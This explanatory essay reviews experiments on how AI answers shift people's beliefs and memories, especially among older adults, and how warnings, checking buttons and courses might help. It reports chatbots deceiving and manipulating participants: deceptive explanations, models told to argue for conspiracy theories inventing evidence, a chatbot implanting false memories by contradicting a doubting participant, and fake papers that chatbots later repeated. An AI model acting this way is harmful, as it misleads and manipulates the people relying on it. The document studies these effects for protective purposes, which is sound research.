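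Averages also don't capture how recognising that they don't know something can prompt people to seek help. Outside a quiz, a person who realises she doesn't know whether she can take ibuprofen with warfarin will probably ask somebody, but she has no reason to ask if she thinks she has the answer. A tool could give her more right answers over a year and still make her less likely to ask a pharmacist on the one occasion when it matters. None of these experiments measured whether people stop looking for other answers once they have one from an AI, but that is the most worrying possible consequence of the results.

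### Beliefs before and after

Another objection is that people don't have convictions about the colour of a cartoon turtle, so a participant may type the AI's answer and report high confidence without really believing it. To measure a change in belief, researchers need to ask about the same statement before and after participants see the AI's answer.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 Americans, whose average age was 39. Each person rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system called the statement true or false, and the person could change the rating. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw a sentence or two of explanation.

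A wrong verdict from the AI alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72. An explanation added another 0.32 and 0.72 points to these effects. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not clearly better protected. Those who said they knew a lot about the subject of a false headline believed it slightly more after a misleading explanation. People were less inclined to believe a false headline when the AI's explanation didn't logically support its verdict.

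The trivia results are less reliable than the headline results. Danry and colleagues give an AI's statement that a plane's black box is bright orange as an example of a deceptive explanation, but flight recorders really are bright orange. If the researchers used the same answer key in the experiment, they marked people wrong for believing a true explanation. The headlines were a separate set and don't have this problem.

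DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans and compared those who also saw fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT with a separate group who did not. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, the share of people who believed it was 13 percentage points lower than in the group without fact-checks. When ChatGPT expressed uncertainty about a false headline, belief was 9 points higher. Expressing uncertainty can therefore mislead people too, perhaps because they take it to mean that the story may contain some truth.

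Fact-checks written by people improved participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 18 points, while ChatGPT's made no clear difference overall. The human fact-checks had an advantage because they were always right and began by stating plainly whether the claim was true or false. ChatGPT was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines. A current chatbot with web search would probably do much better.

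Conspiracy theories are a harder test because people care about them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were uncertain about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each then talked with an AI that argued for or against the theory. In the experiment with a standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 12 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 13 when it argued against. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99.

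When the researchers told newer models to argue for a theory and allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

So AI can change beliefs about more than trivia. But these were whole conversations designed to persuade people who had not made up their minds, whereas an ordinary confident error is accidental and may be a single sentence in a longer answer. The change may also have been fairly shallow. People persuaded to believe a theory were not clearly more willing to post in favour of it on social media, although people argued out of a theory became much less willing to post in favour of it.

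People seem to respond to evidence, or to what looks like evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with AI substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect weakened much only when the AI was told to persuade without facts and arguments. Costello and colleagues found that about 23% of GPT-4o's factual claims in favour of a conspiracy theory were plainly false. When they told it to use only accurate claims, it raised belief by 5 points instead of 12. Changing one's mind in response to facts is a good habit, but it leaves people vulnerable to invented facts.

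After researchers told people that GPT-4o had misled them and had it rebut the false claims in a second conversation, people's belief fell by 15 points, to slightly below where it had started. But someone who reads a wrong answer about her pension isn't told that the AI has misled her. The experiment also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because research ethics required the researchers to correct them immediately.

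### A week later

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) did test whether false memories last. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute video of a shop robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question mentioned the place "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. People answered in a written survey, to a chatbot that only asked the questions, or to a chatbot that also commented on each answer. The researchers had told this last chatbot to confirm the false details and elaborate on them. The table gives the share of the five false details that people remembered as real.

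| | Straight away | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 11% | 20% |
| Written survey | 22% | 29% |
| Chatbot that only asked questions | 27% | 28% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36% | 37% |

The false memories from the more talkative chatbot had not faded after a week. However, people who had heard no misleading questions made more mistakes of their own by then, so the difference between the two groups shrank from 26 points to 16. People who had spoken to the talkative chatbot also remained more confident in their false memories.

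In one conversation, the chatbot implied that one of the robbers had a tattoo, and the participant doubted it. The chatbot replied that what the participant said didn't match the records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it.

This is the best evidence that the effect of a chatbot's false statements can last, but it concerns memories of a video, not beliefs about facts. A similar everyday case would be a man who asks a chatbot about a letter from the pension office he has already thrown away. If the chatbot assumes the letter set a deadline, he may come to remember one. There is no comparable evidence for ordinary factual questions. Marcoccia and colleagues did not question their participants again, so we don't know whether any of them kept believing that the team in *Bend It Like Beckham* wears yellow.

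### Older people in these experiments

Marcoccia and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and do not report their ages. Shaw and Nave recruited through Prolific and a university laboratory, and they list age among the questions for future research. Few people over 65 sign up for such sites, and those who do may not be typical of their age group. DeVerna and colleagues matched their sample to the American population by age, but their main comparisons combine all ages.

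Two of the experiments tested for a link with age. Costello and colleagues found no reliable one in their sample of nearly 4,000. Chan and colleagues found none either, but with 200 people their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. Both teams looked for a trend across all adults, which could miss a change that begins at 75.

Only Tamura and colleagues compared a substantial group of people over 65 with younger people before and after they heard from an AI. The older adults seemed somewhat more likely to reverse their moral judgments, but the researchers calculate that their sample could reliably detect only effects of about medium size or larger. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found that older people were better than younger ones at distrusting misleading explanations of factual answers. None of these experiments includes separate figures by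 age for the drop in "I don't know" answers or the rise in confidence.

Indirect evidence doesn't settle whether older adults would be easier or harder to mislead than younger people. Shaw and Nave found that people who did better on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, followed wrong advice less often. This ability declines on average in later life. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, frequent AI users were harder to persuade, and most people over 65 don't use chatbots. Both findings suggest that older adults would be easier to mislead. But in both sets of experiments, people who trusted AI more were more easily swayed, and older adults' stated trust is, if anything, slightly lower than younger people's.

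In Pew's survey, older adults were more likely than younger adults to say they weren't sure how AI would affect society. If they are also more willing to say "I don't know" about facts, an AI answer at the top of a search page could change their behaviour more than younger people's, by replacing more of those "I don't know" responses. Researchers could test this cheaply by repeating Study 4 with people over 65 and asking about medicines and pensions instead of films.

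## Warnings, checking buttons and training

A company that wants people to check AI answers can warn them that the answers may be wrong, which helps those who haven't thought of checking. It can also give them a button that does the checking, for those who find it too much trouble. Teachers can show people who don't know how to check answers how to do it themselves.

No single obstacle to checking answers stands out among chatbot users as a whole. *When Should I Trust This?* surveyed 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 86 who used AI at least once a month. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement was 2.9 that fact-checking takes too much time and 2.7 that they were unsure how to do it. Only 14 people said they always verified answers, and only 39 said they never did. Most users can evidently check and sometimes do, so it is harder to get them to check the answers that most need checking. These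 averages could still hide a group of older users who find checking slow and confusing.

### Warnings

People can only heed a warning they notice. In a German online experiment described by Hedrih (2026) in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, some people read a nutrition text labelled as written by AI. The label made little difference to their ratings, but only about 42% of them recalled any mention of a source. In a Michigan poll, 92% of older Americans said they want to know when information comes from AI, and they may need something more visible than a line of small print. Chatbots' medical warnings have also become rarer, according to O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*.

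Even when people notice a warning, it may not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. *When Should I Trust This?* reports an experiment in which 5,151 Americans aged 18 to 89 each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer about the care of a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The researchers decided at random whether the answer was right or wrong and, for most participants, whether it came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage.

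On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked "high confidence" at 3.77 on average and those marked "low confidence" at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The label's effect was similar for right and wrong answers.

A label like this is useful only if it is accurate. If every right answer were labelled high-confidence and every wrong one low-confidence, the two effects would add up, and people would rate right answers about 0.3 points above wrong ones. If the labels were reversed, the effects would cancel out and people would rate right and wrong answers the same. A permanent notice that chatbots make mistakes is like a low-confidence label on every answer, so at best it lowers belief in all of them equally.

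A high-confidence label could also discourage checking. The researchers interviewed eight young AI users. One, a 23-year-old woman, took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Others took "85%" to mean that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source.

At the end of the experiment, the researchers told people whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a sign of confidence, trust in the chatbot fell by 1.4 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 points if it was right. Learning that the answer was wrong affected trust far more than seeing a hint that it might be wrong.

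### Buttons that check the answer

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested a checking button on 477 American adults, who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. All of them received false health claims, including one that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

The researchers randomly varied how conversational the assistant was and what help people got with checking its claims. According to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, the chattier version greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and showed its answers letter by letter, as if someone were typing. For checking, some people got no help, some saw only a cue, some had to click a button to check the claim before they could continue, and some could choose whether to click.

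People found the false claims more credible when the assistant was more conversational. According to Век, the chatty style made the assistant seem less cold and mechanical, though not more accurate or objective, and people who saw it that way trusted it more. Because people were assigned to the versions at random, this is good evidence that the style itself raised trust. But the false claims stayed on the screen for only about eight seconds, much less time than people usually have to think about a chatbot's answer.

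The cue alone made almost no difference. It is unclear how far this result applies to warnings, because accounts of the cue differ. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. The newspaper Век describes a button that invited people to check the information but didn't work when they tried it. If the newspaper's account is right, the result is weaker evidence that warnings fail.

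Trust fell only among people who clicked a working button. Of the 122 who could choose, 61 clicked. People who saw no display of uncertainty opened links about as often in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, who think the prominent links and built-in search panel may have encouraged checking. When checking is made easy, people therefore seem to do it about half the time, at least in experiments where they have little else to do.

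### Why the people who chose to click are weaker evidence

The 61 people who clicked may already have been more suspicious than the 61 who didn't. If so, they would have trusted the assistant less even if the button had done nothing, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of the check.

The solution is to compare everyone who was offered the button with everyone who wasn't, because chance alone separated those groups. If the offer has no effect on people who ignore it, then

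$$\text{effect of clicking} = \frac{\text{average trust without the offer} - \text{average trust with the offer}}{\text{share who clicked}}.$$

In an invented example, average trust is 5.0 on a seven-point scale without the checking button. With the button, half the people click, and average trust is 3.8 among those who click and 5.4 among those who don't, or 4.6 overall. Comparing clickers with non-clickers suggests that clicking lowers trust by 1.6 points. Comparing the randomised groups and dividing by the share who clicked gives (5.0 − 4.6) ÷ 0.5, or 0.8 points. The other 0.8 points came from the suspicion that made people click.

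The compulsory check avoids this problem because suspicious and trusting people alike had to click. It should therefore provide stronger evidence than the voluntary one, but in their published summary, Liao and Sundar attribute the fall in credibility to "acting on" the check without separating people who had to click from people who chose to. The summary also gives no effect sizes or results by age, although participants ranged from 18 to 77. Nothing in it suggests that older people would respond differently, but with about 60 people in each of the eight groups, even a fairly large age difference could be hard to detect.

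A more basic limitation is that every claim was false, so an accurate button could only lower belief, as could one that labeled everything false. To test whether buttons help people tell true claims from false ones, researchers would have to include true claims and see whether people still believed them after checking.

### What a real button would have to do

A real checking button will make mistakes. Suppose an AI tool gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and its button flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The button will then flag 80 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so a user who rejects every flagged answer rejects more right answers than wrong ones. If the user looks up the flagged answers instead, they have only 170 to check rather than 1,000, and can still catch 80% of the errors.

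These figures hold only if the button can detect errors the tool missed. If the same language model writes the answer and checks it, it may well repeat its mistake. Users might not worry about this. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment in which 291 Americans saw headlines in mock social media posts, some with fact-checks by AI and some with fact-checks by people. Participants trusted both about equally, though they thought people were better at comparing evidence from several sources, which is the main thing a checking button has to do.

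Compulsory checks also take time. At half a minute per check, someone who asks ten questions a day will spend about 30 hours a year on them. She will probably learn to click without reading, as most people do with cookie notices. Each participant in the experiment by Liao and Sundar sent only one question, so it can't show how people would treat compulsory checks after dozens of them. Companies could keep much of the benefit by requiring checks only for the most dangerous subjects, such as doses and combinations of medicines.

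### Reading about the source, and what to do without one

The best-known method that courses teach is lateral reading, which means leaving a web page to find out what others say about its claims and the people behind it. Suppose a man finds a page about arthritis from an organisation called the Joint Wellness Institute. The institute controls the layout, spelling and "About us" section he might check on the page, but if he searches for its name in a new tab, he may find within a minute that it sells the supplement it recommends.

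With an AI answer, the man has no website to investigate. He can look up the company that made the chatbot, but its reputation is little guide to whether a particular claim about arthritis is true. He has to start with the claim and look for a source that ought to know, such as a national arthritis charity. If he doesn't recognise the source he finds, he can read laterally about it.

An older adult can start checking an answer with the links in it. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) advises treating a chatbot's references as suggestions to check rather than as facts. He should find out who wrote a linked page even if it supports the answer, because the answer may be based on that page. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's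 disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots sent users to potentially misleading information from private clinics that sell stem cell treatments for these conditions.

Checking an answer with a second chatbot can fail because both chatbots may rely on the same false page. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes fake papers about an invented disease. They included a nonexistent university and a sentence stating that the whole paper was made up. Within weeks, chatbots were mentioning the disease to users who described their symptoms.

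A web search isn't always safer than a chatbot. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above the search results did worse. These were political stories spread deliberately, so the result may not apply to pensions or medicines. Still, someone who knows which organisation has the answer would do better to go straight to its website than to search and read whatever comes up first.

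*Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation*, an interview study with older adults, notes that media courses have often taught people to look for misspellings and awkward layouts as signs of misinformation. These lessons have lost much of their value because false AI answers usually have neither.

### Courses for older adults

The best-evaluated course for older adults predates ChatGPT. MediaWise, a non-profit journalism organisation, ran MediaWise for Seniors, a standalone online course, during the 2020 American election. In about an hour, it used videos, exercises and quizzes to teach lateral reading and how to trace a photograph to its origin. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* compares 143 people who took the course (average age 67) with 238 who didn't (average age 64). Both groups judged six headlines at the start and six different ones later.

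The course group's share of correct judgments rose from 64% to 85%, while the other group's hardly changed, going from 55% to 57%. The researchers also reported results for true and false headlines separately, so readers can tell whether people judged better or just became more suspicious. The right-hand column of the table shows made-up results for a course that only makes people suspicious.

| | Before MediaWise | After MediaWise | After a course in suspicion (invented) |
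|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines judged correctly | 52% | 88% | 40% |
| False headlines judged correctly | 75% | 82% | 90% |
| All judgments correct, if half the headlines are true | 64% | 85% | 65% |
| All judgments correct, if 90% are true | 54% | 87% | 45% |

The invented course would look slightly helpful in a test with equal numbers of true and false headlines, but it would do considerable harm where most claims are true. MediaWise for Seniors, by contrast, made people much more willing to believe true headlines and somewhat better at rejecting false ones. They had been too suspicious at first, and the course largely corrected that.

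The MediaWise researchers mention an earlier course in the United States and India that made people more likely to reject both false and true news. In another study they cite, the extra suspicion of true news disappeared within a week, while suspicion of false news lasted. Testing people on the day of a course can therefore make the course look worse than it is.

The MediaWise result has weaknesses too. People chose to take the course, so they were probably keener to improve than the other group. The researchers also compared them with just the 80 people in that group who said they would be interested in such a course. The results were similar, but saying yes to a survey question takes less motivation than finishing a course. The final test came immediately after the course, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

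It is also unclear how much of the skill would carry over to AI answers. People said they had looked up about 4% of the headlines before the course and 71% after it. All the headlines came from stories that the fact-checking website Snopes had already investigated, so anyone who searched for one had a good chance of finding the verdict. A woman checking what a chatbot told her about her own pension would have no published verdict to look up, so she would have to find the rule and work out whether it applied to her.

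Looking things up can fail when the question is hard. One participant in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only four of the eight questions right. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have given the same score on average.

Courses on AI itself are newer, and their evaluations are weaker. The 2025 study *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* evaluated Litti, a chatbot that teaches older adults about AI. Participants' scores for AI knowledge, safety and ethics rose after they used it. However, there was no comparison group, and many participants were highly educated and had used AI before. The gains may be real, but higher scores for AI knowledge don't establish that people can spot a wrong answer.

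*Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (2026) describes a workshop for 25 older adults built around a voice-operated community chatbot. The participants had less experience with AI than Litti's users, and 92% described their knowledge of it as limited or nonexistent. But they weren't new to technology, since 84% went online several times a day. The researchers examined whether the workshop changed participants' trust in the chatbot and how usable they found it. Whether a change in trust was good would depend on how trustworthy the chatbot was.

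General digital courses have a similar gap. The review *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* includes a Singapore programme, Project Wire Up, which taught 138 people aged 55 and over at home, usually for three months. The programme measured digital literacy, which is not the same as judging answers well.

Using a chatbot as the teacher may make people depend on it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news headlines and their pictures were real, and discussed their judgments with an AI system. They were 21% more accurate during the AI sessions, but by the fourth week they did 15% worse on new items without the AI's help. Boredom might explain some of the decline, but people may also have learned to rely on the AI instead of judging for themselves. People's judgment improved after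 the MediaWise course, perhaps because it made them do their own searches.

None of these AI courses measured whether older people became better at accepting correct AI answers and rejecting wrong ones. A trial could measure this by giving the course to a random half of its volunteers. Everyone would then judge 20 AI answers, about 16 of them correct, immediately after the course and again three months later. Participants should be free to look things up, because the course is meant to teach them to do that.

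### Checking an answer about a medicine

Suppose a 72-year-old man has just been prescribed labetalol tablets and asks a chatbot about the dose. The chatbot gives him the wrong answer used in the experiment in *When Should I Trust This?*. The answer is fluent, gives exact figures, and ends by advising him to consult a healthcare professional, as the right answer in the experiment also did.

He should first write down what the answer claims, including the drug, its form, the condition it treats and the amounts. "Labetalol tablets for high blood pressure, starting at 500 mg twice a day" is specific enough to check, unlike the question "Is this answer about labetalol correct?"

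The best source is the label on his own box, because it shows what his doctor decided for him. He can then check the chatbot's general figures against the leaflet inside or the official prescribing information. Both come from the manufacturer under a regulator's supervision and don't depend on the chatbot.

| | Chatbot's answer | Correct figures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting dose | 500 mg twice a day | 100 mg twice a day |
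| Usual dose | 1,000–2,000 mg twice a day | 200–400 mg twice a day |
| Highest daily total for some patients | 5,000–7,400 mg | 1,200–2,400 mg |

The chatbot's starting dose is five times too high. To be sure the disagreement is real, he needs to compare total daily doses for the same form of the drug. "200 mg a day" is the same daily dose as "100 mg twice a day". A page about labetalol injections will show much smaller amounts, which can't be used to check a figure for tablets.

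Even if every figure agreed, he still wouldn't have a full answer. The American prescribing information adds that most older patients need only 100 to 200 mg twice a day, because some of them clear the drug more slowly. The correct answer in the experiment left that out. Omissions like this are harder to notice than errors because there is nothing on the screen to check.

A claim can also appear without the purpose it applies to. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* describes a 60-year-old man who read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. That is true for some uses, such as disinfecting a hot tub, but he ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months and spent three weeks in hospital with hallucinations. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none made that mistake, but he found that they left things out.

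The man with the labetalol should therefore consult a pharmacist if the sources disagree, if the label on his box doesn't match the leaflet, or if he can't tell whether the advice applies to him. He should do so in any case if he takes other medicines or has asthma, since labetalol can make breathing dangerously difficult for people with asthma. Until he gets an answer, he should follow the label and not change the dose or stop the tablets on his own, because stopping suddenly can also be dangerous. If he has already taken the chatbot's dose, he should call a poison line or the emergency services at once.
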